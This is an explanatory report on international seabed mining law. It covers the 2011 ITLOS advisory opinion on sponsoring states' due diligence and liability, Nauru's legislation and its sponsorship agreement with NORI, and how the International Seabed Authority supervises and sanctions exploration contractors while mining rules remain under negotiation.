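The Chamber ruled that a sponsoring state cannot satisfy UNCLOS by putting all of its requirements in a private agreement with the company, because Annex III expressly calls for laws, regulations and administrative measures (paragraph 223). It also reasoned that only the company could enforce such an agreement against the sponsor, so other states and victims could not rely on it. The agreement might also be secret, in which case outsiders could not check whether the sponsor had done its job. The ISA asked sponsors only for a certificate in which they accepted responsibility (paragraph 225).

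The Chamber described the necessary laws in general terms and left the details to each state.

- They must make the contractor's obligations enforceable (paragraph 239).
- They must be at least as strict on the environment as the ISA's own rules (paragraph 240).
- They must be in force for as long as the contract is, and must cover obligations that continue after exploration ends (paragraphs 219 and 221).
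- The sponsor should keep them under review (paragraph 222).

A sponsor may also need rules on a company's finances and technical ability, and penalties for breaches. The Chamber mentioned German and Czech legislation but did not present either as a model. It was reluctant to go further because it regarded such measures as policy choices (paragraph 227). That restraint is understandable in a court, but it left Nauru without the certainty it had asked for. Nauru knew it needed a statute and some active oversight, but not how many inspectors would be enough.

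The Chamber also held that a company may sign a contract with the ISA before its sponsor has passed any law (paragraph 219). The sponsor would be failing in its duty of diligence in the meantime, but the contract would be valid. The Council approved both applications on 19 July 2011 (French 2011, *From the Depths*). During the debate, Germany reminded the other members that sponsors should have measures in place for active supervision. NORI signed its contract three days after the approval, but Nauru did not pass its seabed mining statute until 2015.

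The judges could not check whether any sponsor followed their advice, so Poisel was optimistic in expecting the opinion to ensure that seabed mining would "operate within strict limits".

### One standard for rich and poor sponsors

UNCLOS provides for promoting developing countries' participation in seabed mining, and Nauru argued that heavy liability would keep them out. The Chamber replied that UNCLOS helps those countries through specific provisions, such as those on reserved areas, training and technology transfer. None of these provisions lowers a developing country's general duties as a sponsor (paragraphs 156–158).

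The Chamber then warned that, under a lower standard, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries in poor ones "in the hope of being subjected to less burdensome regulations and controls" (paragraph 159). It said the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience" would undermine the protection of the marine environment and of the common heritage. The phrase comes from shipping, where owners register vessels in countries that regulate them lightly.

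Precaution is the one exception, because the Rio Declaration asks states to apply it "according to their capabilities", so richer sponsors may have to take stricter precautions. The Chamber interpreted capability as the scientific knowledge and technical means available to a particular state (paragraph 162), which is more precise than dividing countries into developed and developing. It also said that developing states should receive assistance, including training.

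The equal standard is difficult for a small administration to meet. Anton and colleagues predicted that developing sponsors would ask the companies themselves to pay for the laws and officials needed to regulate them, or would look for a richer co-sponsor. Company funding is sensible as long as the government sets the fee and decides how to spend it. But a regulator that depends on one company for its budget will find it hard to suspend that company's work.

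Freestone thought the ruling went "a long way" towards preventing sponsorship of convenience. It removed the legal advantage of choosing a poor state as sponsor. A company could still gain in practice if its sponsor had the right statute but few people to enforce it, and a certificate of sponsorship would not show whether the statute was enforced.

### When the sponsor has to pay

A sponsoring state is liable for damage its contractor causes only if the state failed in its own duties and that failure led to the damage. The claimant has to prove the causal link, because the Chamber refused to presume it (paragraph 182). The Chamber rejected strict liability, which several participants in the case wanted and which would have made sponsors pay for damage even if they had done nothing wrong (paragraph 189).

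This can be a heavy burden. If a sponsor skipped an inspection and a pipe later burst, for example, the claimant would have to show that the inspection would have found the fault and that the sponsor would then have had it repaired.

If a claim succeeds, the sponsor owes the actual amount of the damage, without a cap (paragraph 195). But the contractor pays first, and once it has paid in full, nobody can claim from the sponsor (paragraph 202). When two states sponsor the same company, the victim can claim the full amount the sponsors owe from either of them (paragraph 192), so victims benefit from having a wealthy co-sponsor.

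Suppose a contractor neglects the pipe that carries nodules to its ship. The pipe breaks, and the spill ruins part of a neighbouring contractor's site and a protected zone. The damage comes to $500 million. The contractor has $80 million in assets and $120 million in insurance, so it can pay $200 million. Its sponsor had good laws, inspected the ship regularly and had no warning of the fault.

The sponsor owes nothing, and the remaining $300 million is the liability gap. The table shows how the result changes with the facts. Its second row assumes that the sponsor's failure caused all of the damage.

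| Facts | Contractor pays | Sponsor owes | Left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor at fault, sponsor diligent | $200 million | Nothing | $300 million |
| Contractor at fault, sponsor's carelessness caused the damage | $200 million | $300 million | Nothing, if the sponsor can pay |
| Contractor at fault, sponsor careless, but the damage would have happened anyway | $200 million | Nothing | $300 million |
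| Contractor did nothing wrongful, sponsor diligent | Nothing | Nothing | $500 million |

Even in the second row, a small sponsor that was fully liable might be unable to pay, which makes the gap in compensation wider in practice than in law. On Freestone's figures, $300 million was almost nine times Nauru's annual GDP.

If no damage occurs, a careless sponsor is still in breach under general international law (paragraph 210), though there would be no loss to compensate.

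The Chamber was also unsure who could claim for damage to a place that belongs to nobody. It suggested that the ISA might claim on behalf of mankind, and that other mining companies, other users of the sea and coastal states perhaps could too. Each party to UNCLOS might also have a claim, because the duty to protect the Area is owed to all of them (paragraphs 179–180). Nobody has tested these suggestions in a real claim.

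### Should the sponsor cover the gap?

Some states argued that the sponsor should pay whatever the contractor could not, even if the sponsor had been diligent. The Chamber found "no room" in UNCLOS for such residual liability (paragraph 204) and held that general international law could not fill the gap either (paragraph 209). It suggested that the ISA consider a trust fund instead.

Anton and colleagues thought the law was moving the other way. They cited the International Law Commission's principles on hazardous activities, under which the operator pays first and the state should ensure that more money is available if that is not enough. This would be fairer to victims, who had no say in choosing either the contractor or its sponsor. But Annex III expressly frees a sponsor from liability if it has taken reasonable measures, so a court could hardly order it to pay. Freestone, who expected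 some commentators to be disappointed, also thought the wording of UNCLOS weighed heavily against strict liability.

A policy argument also supports the Chamber's answer. If even diligent sponsors had to pay for all the damage their contractors caused, few small states could afford to take part, which was Nauru's original complaint. A compromise would be strict liability with a cap, which the Chamber noted is common in treaties on nuclear energy and oil pollution (paragraph 194). This might even suit small sponsors better than the present rule, because they would pay a predictable amount after any accident. Under the present rule, careful sponsors pay nothing, but the liability of careless ones is unlimited. The Chamber could not create such a scheme itself, but the ISA's members could put one into their rules for commercial mining.

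A trust fund also raises difficulties, including who would pay into it. The ISA had 21 contractors in early 2026. If each paid $1 million a year, the fund would take more than 14 years, excluding interest, to cover the $300 million cost of one accident. It would therefore need either compulsory insurance alongside it or a much larger levy once mining began. The ISA's draft rules for commercial mining provide for a compensation fund, but its members have not adopted those rules.

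### How the space rule differs

Bin Cheng reads Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty as treating a company's breach as its state's own. Under that reading, the diligent sponsor in the example would have to pay the $300 million that the contractor could not. The Chamber expressly ruled out such attribution for the seabed, where UNCLOS "does not provide for the attribution of activities of sponsored contractors to sponsoring States" (paragraph 182). Curtis Schmeichel reads Article VI more narrowly, which would bring the two treaties much closer, since a state would answer under both only for its own failure to supervise.

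### Due diligence in later cases

In 2015 the full tribunal of ITLOS applied the Chamber's reasoning to fishing, in an advisory opinion for a group of West African states on foreign vessels that fished illegally in their waters. It held that the state whose flag a vessel flies has the same kind of "responsibility to ensure" as a sponsoring state, and that a breach depends on what the flag state did to prevent illegal fishing, so the number of illegal catches does not by itself prove one.

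The International Court of Justice dealt with the opposite situation later that year, when Costa Rica had built a road along a river on its border with Nicaragua. Nicaragua could not prove that the road had caused significant harm, but the court held that Costa Rica had still broken its obligations by starting work without assessing the risk. A state that sponsors seabed mining can therefore be in breach before any equipment reaches the seabed if no impact assessment has been done.

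The 2016 South China Sea arbitration, which the Philippines brought against China, is still the best illustration of the Chamber's point that a law is not enough if officials do not enforce it. Chinese fishing crews had taken endangered turtles and giant clams from coral reefs. China had laws to protect wildlife, but the arbitral tribunal found that its authorities knew what the crews were doing and failed to stop them, and that government ships had protected some of the boats. The tribunal held that China had failed to exercise due diligence. China rejected the award.

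Two advisory opinions on climate change raised the due diligence standard for grave risks. On 21 May 2024 ITLOS advised a commission of small island states that greenhouse gas emissions pollute the sea and that states must exercise stringent due diligence to control them, because the harm may be serious and irreversible. The International Court of Justice also called for a stringent standard in 2025. Commercial seabed mining could also cause serious and irreversible harm, since nodules take millions of years to form and the animals that live on them cannot return until the nodules re-form.

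In its climate opinion, ITLOS also accepted that the way states carry out the duty may vary with their capabilities and resources. The International Court of Justice took a similar view in its own climate opinion, though neither court accepted poverty as a general excuse. A small sponsoring state could cite these passages to argue for lighter duties than the Chamber allowed in 2011, but the argument is not very strong because sponsorship is voluntary. Every country produces emissions and cannot avoid the duty to limit them, whereas a government that cannot supervise a mining company is free to refuse to sponsor it.

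The Chamber heard its first contentious case about the Area in June 2026, when NORI and its Tongan counterpart challenged an ISA inquiry into whether they had complied with their contracts. Both companies now belong to The Metals Company, which had announced plans to mine under American law, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). The ISA objected to Nauru taking part in the first stage of NORI's case, but the Chamber let Nauru speak because UNCLOS gives a sponsoring state the right to participate in its contractor's disputes, as ITLOS's *Case concerning an inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026) records. Nauru therefore has a right to be heard when NORI sues the ISA, even though it also has a duty to help the ISA control NORI. The case concerns the ISA's conduct, so the Chamber has still not had to decide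 whether a particular sponsor was diligent enough.

Lawyers also disagree about how much of this law binds a country outside UNCLOS, such as the United States. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that prevention, due diligence and prior impact assessment are customary duties that bind every state that allows mining in the Area. The claim about impact assessment is well supported, since the Chamber described that duty as customary in 2011. Mathlouthi also treats Article 209(2) of UNCLOS, which requires national pollution rules to be no less effective than the international ones, as evidence of what customary due diligence demands. This is more doubtful, because a state that stayed out of UNCLOS can say it never accepted the ISA's rules as a measure of its own conduct. Mathlouthi proposes that the ISA Council ask the Chamber for a second advisory opinion on this point,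 which it could do without the consent of the United States.

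## What have sponsoring states written into their own laws since 2011?

After the Seabed Disputes Chamber ruled in 2011 that sponsoring states need laws as well as contracts, the Council of the International Seabed Authority (ISA) invited governments to submit theirs. The ISA's *Laws, regulations and administrative measures adopted by sponsoring States and other members* (2026) lists 44 states whose laws, or information about them, were in its database by 8 May 2026. That total is a poor measure of how many sponsors have passed laws, because many of the 44 do not sponsor anyone. According to the ISA's *National Legislation Database*, landlocked Zambia submitted a pollution act and Oman submitted a decree on oil and gas.

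Twenty states sponsor the ISA's current contractors, counting every member of Interoceanmetal, a consortium of Cuba and five eastern European countries. Judging by the titles in the database, eleven of them have a statute specifically on deep seabed mining.

| Entry in the ISA database | Sponsoring states |
|---|---|
| Specific statute passed or revised since 2011 | Belgium (2013, replaced 2024), China (2016), Cook Islands (2019), Kiribati (2017), Nauru (2015, replaced 2024), Singapore (2015), Tonga (2014), United Kingdom (2014) |
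| Older specific statute | Czechia (2000), Germany (1995), Japan (1982) |
| Other laws or information only | Cuba, France, India, Russia, South Korea |
| No entry | Bulgaria, Jamaica, Poland, Slovakia |

A state with no entry may still have a law, since governments choose what to send. A statute also matters less where the contractor is the government itself, as in India and South Korea. Jamaica's absence is more awkward because the country sponsors a private company and hosts the ISA's headquarters.

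States that want to legislate have models to copy. Pacific governments have had a regional framework since 2012, and the Pew Charitable Trusts (2020) published a template law with explanatory notes. Mauritius, which does not yet sponsor anyone, told the ISA in May 2026 that its attorney general was reviewing a bill on mining beyond national jurisdiction.

The laws differ in form. Britain amended a licensing statute from 1981, while Singapore passed a new law, the *Deep Seabed Mining Act 2015*. The Cook Islands has minerals in its own waters, so its *Seabed Minerals Act 2019* covers those as well as sponsorship in the Area. Both that act and Nauru's law set qualification criteria for sponsorship. Nauru's law is worth reading closely because it can be compared with Nauru's public agreement with NORI.

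### What Nauru can demand

Under Nauru's *Seabed Minerals Authority Act* (2024), an applicant for sponsorship must be a Nauruan company or public enterprise. It must have the skills to do the work and enough money to do it and to pay for accidents. Its directors, and the related companies that would manage or carry out the mining, must have no convictions for fraud or environmental offences and no proven breaches of earlier mining permits. The regulator can take into account how serious an offence was and how long ago it happened.

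A sponsored company must take precautions, use best environmental practices, carry insurance and report accidents immediately. It must also show the regulator its environmental impact statement before the ISA sees it. The regulator can demand a security deposit only after the ISA has granted a mining contract.

Nauru's regulator can fine a company up to $2 million (presumably Australian dollars, the country's currency) for a material breach. Anyone who refuses without a reasonable excuse to hand over information faces up to ten years in prison. The Act requires the regulator to publish each sanction against a sponsored company in the official gazette, apart from confidential details, so sanctions should be easy to trace.

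Nauru's *Seabed Minerals Authority Regulations* (2025) add procedures for observers, real-time monitoring, emergency orders and whistle-blowers. They also give the regulator's chief executive 30 days to assess an application, or 40 with outside experts. That is very little time for a small office to judge the environmental evidence for a deep-sea mine. If the application fee does not cover an expert review, the applicant has to agree to the cost first.

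On paper, the Act meets most of what the Chamber asked for. It makes the ISA's rules enforceable in Nauru and keeps a company's obligations alive after sponsorship ends. Victims can claim compensation in Nauru's Supreme Court, where they can also register the Chamber's decisions. One weakness is that Nauru has no final standards for commercial mining to enforce until the ISA adopts its rules. For now, the Act requires the regulator to consider the ISA's drafts when it assesses an application.

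### How the agreement changes the law

Nauru and NORI signed a new sponsorship agreement on 29 May 2025. NORI's parent, The Metals Company, filed the agreement with the US securities regulator in its *Form 8-K* (2025), with some figures removed. Several of the agreement's terms restrict powers that the Act gives the state.

| Subject | 2024 Act | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Observers | The regulator can send them to ships and offices | NORI can turn away those it considers unsafe or unsuitable |
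| Stopping work | The regulator can order a company to stop an activity | A disputed suspension has no effect until arbitration ends |
| Ending sponsorship | Allowed for serious breaches or in Nauru's interest | The agreement continues if a breach caused Nauru no material damage |
| Supervision fee | Should recover as much of the actual cost as possible | At most US$500,000 in the first year, rising by up to 5% a year |
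| Liability | The company and its affiliates must cover any liability Nauru incurs | The parent does not cover losses from Nauru's own breaches |

If sediment from NORI's machines drifted much further than its plan allows, and the company wilfully ignored repeated warnings, Nauru could order it to stop. But if NORI disputed the reasons, the suspension would not take effect until three arbitrators in Singapore had decided the matter. Nauru could ask a court for an urgent injunction in the meantime. The clause is loosely worded and might even apply to emergencies.

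The rule on ending the agreement is poorly suited to the Area. Damage there would fall mainly on seabed that belongs to mankind, so NORI could commit a serious breach without damaging Nauru. If Nauru did suffer damage, NORI could prevent termination by paying compensation. The Act still lets Nauru revoke the sponsorship certificate to avoid breaking a treaty, but Nauru has promised to end sponsorship only as both the Act and the agreement allow.

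It is also unclear whether the agreement or the Act prevails. The agreement is subject to the Act as it stood on the day of signing, but another clause gives the agreement precedence over any Nauruan law that conflicts with NORI's rights. The earlier version, Nauru's *Sponsorship Agreement* (2017), took precedence only over discriminatory laws.

Nauru issued its detailed regulations 24 days after signing the new agreement, so NORI could argue that the agreement overrides the rules on observers and emergency orders. Nauru has a good answer, because the agreement makes an exception for laws Nauru needs to meet its international obligations. But arbitrators might have to decide which rules qualify, and NORI could keep working until they ruled.

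Nauru has the legislation that the Chamber required, but its contract weakens some of the law's most useful powers. A court deciding whether Nauru had been diligent would have to consider both the law and the contract.

### What NORI pays

NORI pays the annual supervision fee and would owe a further sum for each tonne of nodules it mined under an ISA contract. The public copy of the agreement omits the rate per tonne.

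The largest sums depend on mining outside the ISA system. If another subsidiary of The Metals Company obtains an American permit and starts commercial mining, NORI will pay Nauru $1 million in the first year, rising to $10 million in the fifth, for a five-year total of $25 million. Under the agreement, total payments come to at least $265 million, and up to $515 million if the parent's market value passes certain thresholds. The two sides have yet to negotiate the later payment schedules, which would cover at least $240 million.

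Nauru also received a warrant to buy about 9.1 million shares in the parent at $4.72 each, on the same two conditions. Buying all the shares would cost about $43 million, so the warrant is valuable only if the share price rises well above $4.72.

Duncan Currie, a lawyer for the Deep-Sea Conservation Coalition, argues that these terms give Nauru an incentive to break international law. In Island Times' *Nauru could earn millions after backing U.S. deep sea mining pathway*, he calls the $265 million "initial payments". It is the minimum total, but his point about the incentive doesn't depend on that. Greenpeace (2026) likewise calls the payments a mechanism based on unlawful mining, and reports that Tonga's revised agreement with its own sponsored company has similar terms. Tonga signed that agreement in New York on 4 August 2025 (Matangi Tonga, 2025).

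The agreement itself gives a different reason for the payments, which is the ISA's long delay in adopting mining rules. The parties expect that delay to frustrate NORI's plans, and the agreement describes the money as compensation for Nauru's continued sponsorship. Under the agreement, Nauru also need not recognize any claim to minerals from the Area except in accordance with UNCLOS.

The payments would be a problem for supervision even if the American route turned out to be lawful. They stop if Nauru withdraws its sponsorship without NORI's consent, so disciplining the company could cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars. Nauru has also promised not to oppose the other subsidiary's American application or mining, except to defend its own rights or reputation. This promise is in tension with Nauru's treaty duty to help the ISA control activities in the Area.

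### Who pays if someone sues Nauru?

Nauru's protection against claims has improved in one respect. In the 2017 agreement, NORI, a subsidiary that might have few assets of its own, indemnified Nauru only for direct damages. In 2025 the parent company signed a separate deed guaranteeing NORI's financial obligations and agreeing to cover Nauru's losses from NORI's activities under an ISA contract.

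However, the deed does not require the parent to pay for losses that result from Nauru's own breach of any law, or for legal proceedings that arise from an alleged breach. Nauru would owe compensation under UNCLOS only if it had failed to be diligent, which would itself be a breach, so this exception seems to remove cover exactly when Nauru would be liable.

If Nauru were the careless sponsor in the earlier spill example, the parent could refuse to reimburse the $300 million that Nauru owed. The parent might also refuse to pay Nauru's legal costs if the claim failed, since the exception covers even an alleged breach.

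Nauru could reply that another clause covers proceedings brought against it under UNCLOS. It could also rely on the Act, which requires an indemnity for any liability that Nauru incurs through the company's activities. These arguments are reasonable, but Nauru would probably have to make them against the only company it could turn to for the money.

The exception is defensible, because a regulator fully insured against its own carelessness would have less reason to be careful, and few companies would agree to provide that insurance. But the exception leaves Nauru without the certainty about liability that it wanted in 2010, and dependent on its regulator doing the job well.

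### Can a small regulator do the job?

The supervision fee gives some idea of what Nauru can afford. It is at most $500,000 in the first year and, with the maximum annual increase, would reach only about $776,000 in the tenth. The fee has to pay for administration, monitoring and Nauru's dealings with the ISA. If the regulator spends more, the Act requires the company only to consider "in good faith" whether to pay the difference. Nauru can add money from its own budget, but the agreement does not oblige NORI to match it.

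NORI's contract area lies more than 6,000 kilometres east of Nauru, and the nodules are about 4,000 metres down. A ship that can survey the seabed at that depth might cost roughly $50,000 a day, though this varies a good deal with the equipment on board. At that price, the whole first-year fee would pay for ten days. A ship travelling from Nauru at 10 knots would need about two weeks to get there. Chartering one from Mexico or California would make more sense but would still leave little time for work on the seabed.

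Nauru may not need its own ship to supervise NORI, because NORI has to give observers access to its vessels, food and accommodation, and the regulator can use real-time data. One or two well-trained observers could catch many problems, such as a broken pipe or a missing record. They would find it harder to judge how far a sediment plume had spread, because they would depend on instruments the company had chosen and placed. NORI can also comment on the regulator's monitoring reports before they are final.

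The capacity problem is therefore partly a problem of independence. Nauru's Act requires the company to pay for its own regulation, as Anton and colleagues expected of developing sponsors. But the agreement caps the fee and requires the regulator to show NORI a budget before each payment. The Act also requires the regulator to help the company prepare its application to the ISA, and forbids Nauru from imposing an "unnecessary" or "duplicate" burden on it. These duties encourage a small office to act as the company's partner.

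Supervision is easier for rich sponsors such as Germany and Japan, which can draw on national research fleets and marine scientists. The Chamber held poorer sponsors to almost the same standard, so a shortage of staff would be a weak defence for Nauru if it missed a fault that a competent inspector would have found.

Small states could narrow the gap by sharing inspectors with other sponsors or relying on the ISA's. Nauru's Act allows its regulator to inspect jointly with the ISA, which fits the sponsor's supporting role under UNCLOS. Nauru's ability to detect a breach would then depend largely on how well the ISA supervised its contractors.

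## How does the International Seabed Authority supervise mining companies by contract?

The ISA has a contract with every company that explores the Area, so it can demand information and punish breaches without going through the sponsoring state. Its contractors report to it every year. As far as the public record shows, it has never fined a contractor or cancelled a contract.

### Who decides

Every party to UNCLOS has a seat in the ISA's Assembly, which meets each year in Kingston, Jamaica, and gives final approval to budgets and rules. The Council holds most of the power over companies. Its 36 members approve contracts, negotiate the rules and decide on sanctions. Four seats go to large consumers of the metals, four to large exporters of them and four to the states that have invested most in seabed mining. The other 24 go to developing states with special interests and to states chosen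 for regional balance.

The Council relies on the Legal and Technical Commission, 41 experts whom it elects to review applications and contractors' reports. They serve part-time, and 30 of them attended the session of June and July 2026 in person, according to Ocean News' *International Seabed Authority's Legal & Technical Commission Advances Contractor Oversight* (2026). The Secretariat deals with contractors between meetings. The Assembly gave it $29.9 million for 2027 and 2028 together, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). This money has to pay for conferences and interpreters as well as oversight.

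### Getting a contract

A company that wants to explore for nodules first needs a certificate from a sponsoring state. It then pays the ISA $500,000 and files a plan of work, which sets out what it will do in the first five years, how it will study the environment and what it expects to spend. It must also accept the ISA's control in writing. The Commission checks the company's finances, its technical ability and the plan before making a recommendation to the Council.

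Governments on the Council would find it hard to refuse a company that the Commission supports. Under the 1994 Implementation Agreement, a favourable recommendation stands unless two thirds of the voting members reject it, including a majority in each of the Council's main interest groups. If the Council does not decide by the deadline, normally 60 days, the approval takes effect automatically.

The contract gives the company the exclusive right to explore an area for one kind of mineral for 15 years, but no permission to mine. Contractors usually have to give back parts of the area as they learn where the best deposits are. The International Seabed Authority reported that Germany's federal geological institute had returned 75% of its sulphide area in the Indian Ocean by May 2026.

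A contractor can apply for extensions of up to five years each. It has to show that it tried in good faith to prepare for mining, but the market or circumstances beyond its control stopped it from doing so. The Council approved all nine applications before it in 2026. One was the third extension of the Interoceanmetal consortium's 15-year contract, which took effect in 2001 and will now last 30 years. The Council also extended NORI's contract while an inquiry into the company's compliance was still open, though several governments insisted that the extension did not prejudge the result.

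### Reserved areas

An applicant for an ordinary nodule contract must offer the ISA two sites, and the ISA chooses one to reserve. Because the company does not know which site it will keep, it has a good reason to offer sites of equal value. Applicants for sulphide or crust contracts can instead offer a stake in a joint venture.

This is the "parallel system", a compromise between states that wanted private companies to mine the Area and states that wanted an international body to do it. The reserved sites are for the Enterprise, a mining company that UNCLOS created within the ISA, or for developing states and the companies they sponsor. The Enterprise still has only an interim head and no mining operation, but contractors from developing states hold seven contracts for reserved sites. Their sponsors are Nauru, Tonga, Kiribati, the Cook Islands, Jamaica, Singapore and China. Singapore and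 China need little help to reach the seabed, but they count as developing states for this purpose.

The International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026) lists 31 exploration contracts in force in early 2026. Nineteen are for nodules, eight for sulphides and four for cobalt-rich crusts on underwater mountains. In July the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) gave the same total, held by 21 contractors. Seventeen contracts cover parts of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Most contractors are governments or bodies that governments own or run, so the ISA often supervises an agency of one of its own members.

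### What contractors have to report

Each contractor sends the ISA an annual report on its exploration, spending and environmental work. The environmental part matters most for later supervision, because the contractor has to record the state of the seabed before anyone mines it, including the animals, the currents and the natural level of sediment in the water. Without this baseline, nobody could show how much damage a mine had done.

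Sissel Eriksen, who chairs the Commission, told the Council in July 2026 that most contractors were carrying out their plans satisfactorily. But many had not explained how their studies would support a future impact assessment, and many had spent far less than projected. The contractors blamed the lack of rules for commercial mining. That is a plausible reason to delay buying equipment but a weaker reason to delay baseline studies, which need years of observations whatever the rules eventually require.

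A contractor that wants to test mining equipment must first submit an environmental impact statement. The German institute filed one in December 2024 for a trial of a small nodule collector, then updated it in February 2026 after the machine fell behind schedule. The trial may now take place in 2027 or 2028.

Every five years the contractor and the ISA's Secretary-General also review the whole contract and agree on a programme for the next five. The ISA's table of recent reviews listed nine at the end of January 2026, of which two were complete. The review for the Belgian contractor Global Sea Mineral Resources was still open three years after its five-year period ended in January 2023.

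Some delays began with a contractor's business partner or parent company. In March 2025, Marawa, which Kiribati sponsors, lost the company that provided its exploration services. It asked the ISA to suspend its obligations until it found another partner, and in December it was still negotiating. UK Seabed Resources' parent went bankrupt, and the subsidiary's review had to wait while a new owner took over and Britain decided whether to continue as sponsor. In both cases the ISA left the contract in force and kept asking for a revised programme. This patience was perhaps sensible, but it let companies keep exclusive rights to large areas while doing little of the work they had promised.

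Exploration contracts require companies to let ISA inspectors board their ships and installations. UNCLOS also provides for a staff of inspectors, but the ISA has yet to establish a permanent inspectorate. It relies on contractors' own reports for most of what happens at sea.

### Sanctions on paper and in practice

| Measure | When the ISA can use it | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to a contractor | The Commission is not satisfied with a report or a reply | Nine contractors in 2025, with more questions in 2026 |
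| Written warning | Before suspension or termination for serious violations | None published |
| Monetary penalty | Any violation, in proportion to its seriousness | None known |
| Suspension or termination | Mainly for "serious, persistent and wilful" violations despite warnings, or for ignoring a final ruling | None known |
| Emergency order | To prevent serious harm to the marine environment | None known against a contractor |

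In practice the ISA relies on questions and publicity. In 2025 the Commission identified nine contractors that needed attention, asked them to reply by 30 November and sent copies to their sponsors. It reviewed the answers in early 2026 and decided to ask further questions, with replies due by 31 May, according to a July report by the International Seabed Authority (2026). Another ISA document describes such contractors as ones whose "performance may not be fully aligned with their contractual obligations" (International Seabed Authority, July 2026). The Commission added no contractors to the list when it reviewed the reports for 2025, Ocean News reported.

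Even a measure as mild as naming contractors seems to have some effect. The Cook Islands contractor wrote to complain about being named, a month after proposing a revised programme of work. In July 2026 the Council welcomed the naming of contractors and asked for it to continue. It also urged sponsoring states to report what they had done about non-compliance.

Outsiders can follow only part of this supervision, because the ISA publishes environmental data and summaries of the Commission's findings but generally not the contractors' annual reports. A scientist can therefore see many of a contractor's measurements but cannot check whether the contractor did everything it had promised.

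The lack of penalties may be partly because exploration does much less harm than mining. Most known failings are late reports, thin studies and low spending, and cancelling a contract for those would be harsh. A fine would be more proportionate, but the ISA has apparently never tried one. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups, argues that if the ISA cannot regulate exploration effectively, it is not ready to regulate mining.

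The Council's voting rules also protect contractors. Suspending a contract requires a two-thirds majority, and a majority within any one of the main interest groups can block it. Three of the four states in the investors' seats could therefore stop a suspension. In July 2026 the Assembly elected France, Germany and South Korea to investor seats, and each holds contracts directly or through a public institute.

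A contractor can also delay a sanction. Except in an emergency, the ISA cannot enforce a fine, suspension or termination until the contractor has had a reasonable chance to challenge it before a court or tribunal. Nauru, NORI's sponsor, accepted a similar delay in its agreement with the company. If both Nauru and the ISA tried to suspend NORI for a disputed breach, the company could keep working for some time unless one of them obtained an urgent order.

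### What the mining rules still have to settle

The ISA calls its set of rules the Mining Code. Its members have adopted rules for exploring all three kinds of mineral, but they are still negotiating the rules for exploitation (commercial mining). The answers to several open questions will determine how much supervision a contract will provide.

Environmental thresholds are the most basic. They would limit effects such as toxicity, cloudy water and noise. An inspector needs a figure for comparison to tell whether a sediment plume breaks the rules. Brazil told the Council that science could not yet support some of the thresholds. The African states want exceeding any threshold to trigger a required response, up to suspension of the mine.

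Members also disagree about what inspectors may do. Some would bar them from interfering with production, which could rule out stopping a machine to examine it. Others doubt that inspectors should enter a company's offices on land, where a state already has jurisdiction. It is unclear who could order a mine to stop in an emergency. The candidates include the Council, a new compliance committee and the Secretary-General. The Council normally meets twice a year, so it would need a faster procedure to respond in time.

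Germany proposed that independent experts monitor at least the early phase of mining, and that data go straight to the ISA wherever possible. Some delegations thought this would duplicate the contractor's own monitoring. That duplication is largely the purpose of the proposal, because the ISA now has few ways to check whether a contractor's figures are right.

Members have not agreed on what kinds of damage liability should cover or whether a parent company should cover its subsidiary's liabilities. One group of states wants contractors to pay only for harm they cause by breaking the rules. Under that version, victims of the $500 million spill in which nobody did anything wrongful would still get nothing unless the planned compensation fund could pay. Members are also working on a test for deciding which state has effective control of a contractor.

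A mining company would pay the ISA royalties for the benefit of mankind, and the Council has to decide how to set and revise the rates. It also has to choose between paying states directly and creating a common heritage fund to which they could apply. UNCLOS requires help for developing countries whose mines on land lose business to seabed mining, which could leave little or nothing to share. Oceans North, a conservation group, cited a study that put such losses at $1.9 billion in a peak year, well above the ISA's likely revenue for the same year.

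### Where the talks stand

The Council finished its second reading of the 107 draft regulations in July 2025. IISD's *ISA Council to Engage in Intersessional Work on Deep Sea Mining Code* describes the text as still "heavily bracketed", meaning full of competing alternatives. Ocean Mining Intel's *The Council of the International Seabed Authority Advances Negotiations* reports that members discussed 29 of their 32 listed open issues in March 2026.

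The July session worked on a third revised text but did not adopt it. Members made progress on whistle-blowers and on how to approach effective control, so PINA's *Deep-sea mining talks end without a framework… again* (2026) is a little harsh in calling the rules no closer to completion. However, the Council set no date for adoption. It asked the Secretariat to circulate a draft timetable by 31 October and to prepare a new text for the March 2027 session.

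By the end of July, 46 countries, more than a quarter of the ISA's members, had called for a moratorium or a precautionary pause on commercial mining. Malawi, Madagascar, Romania, Mauritius, Mozambique and the Republic of the Congo were among the latest. They argue mainly that nobody knows enough about deep-sea life to judge what mining would destroy, and that some of the damage would be permanent. More than 900 marine scientists and policy experts have signed a statement warning of the risks, according to the Geneva Environment Network's *Deep-Sea Mining Governance and the Role of Geneva*. Supporters of seabed mining often answer that it would do less harm than mining on land, but that comparison would not help if the new mines added to those on land instead of replacing them.

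Sponsoring states disagree about a pause. France and Germany support one, although their public institutes hold exploration contracts. The two positions are reasonably consistent, since exploration is supposed to produce the missing knowledge. Nauru says a pause has no basis in UNCLOS and that precaution does not permit an indefinite ban. Japan wants legal certainty for its contractors, and China argues that finishing the rules is the best answer to countries that might mine without the ISA.

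Four contractors, including NORI and UK Seabed Resources, applied for observer status at the Assembly. Members did not grant it, but let them attend the public meetings in 2027 and speak by invitation. The African states welcomed the contractors' practical knowledge but pointed out that they have direct commercial interests.

Nauru has a reasonable legal point, because UNCLOS was written on the assumption that mining would eventually take place. But UNCLOS also requires effective protection of the marine environment. The Council can adopt mining rules only by consensus, so a single member can delay them, and the pause could continue without any formal decision. However, under a two-year rule that Nauru invoked in 2021, a company may apply to mine before the rules are ready.

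### Can one body promote mining and police it?

Critics see a conflict of interest in the ISA's design. UNCLOS directs it both to develop the minerals of the Area and to protect the marine environment. It would collect royalties from the mines it inspected, and through the Enterprise it could mine the seabed itself. When the Council discussed environmental thresholds in July 2026, the Enterprise's interim head, Eden Charles, stressed that the Enterprise needed predictable operating conditions. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the United States broke up the agency that had both collected royalties from offshore oil and enforced the safety rules.

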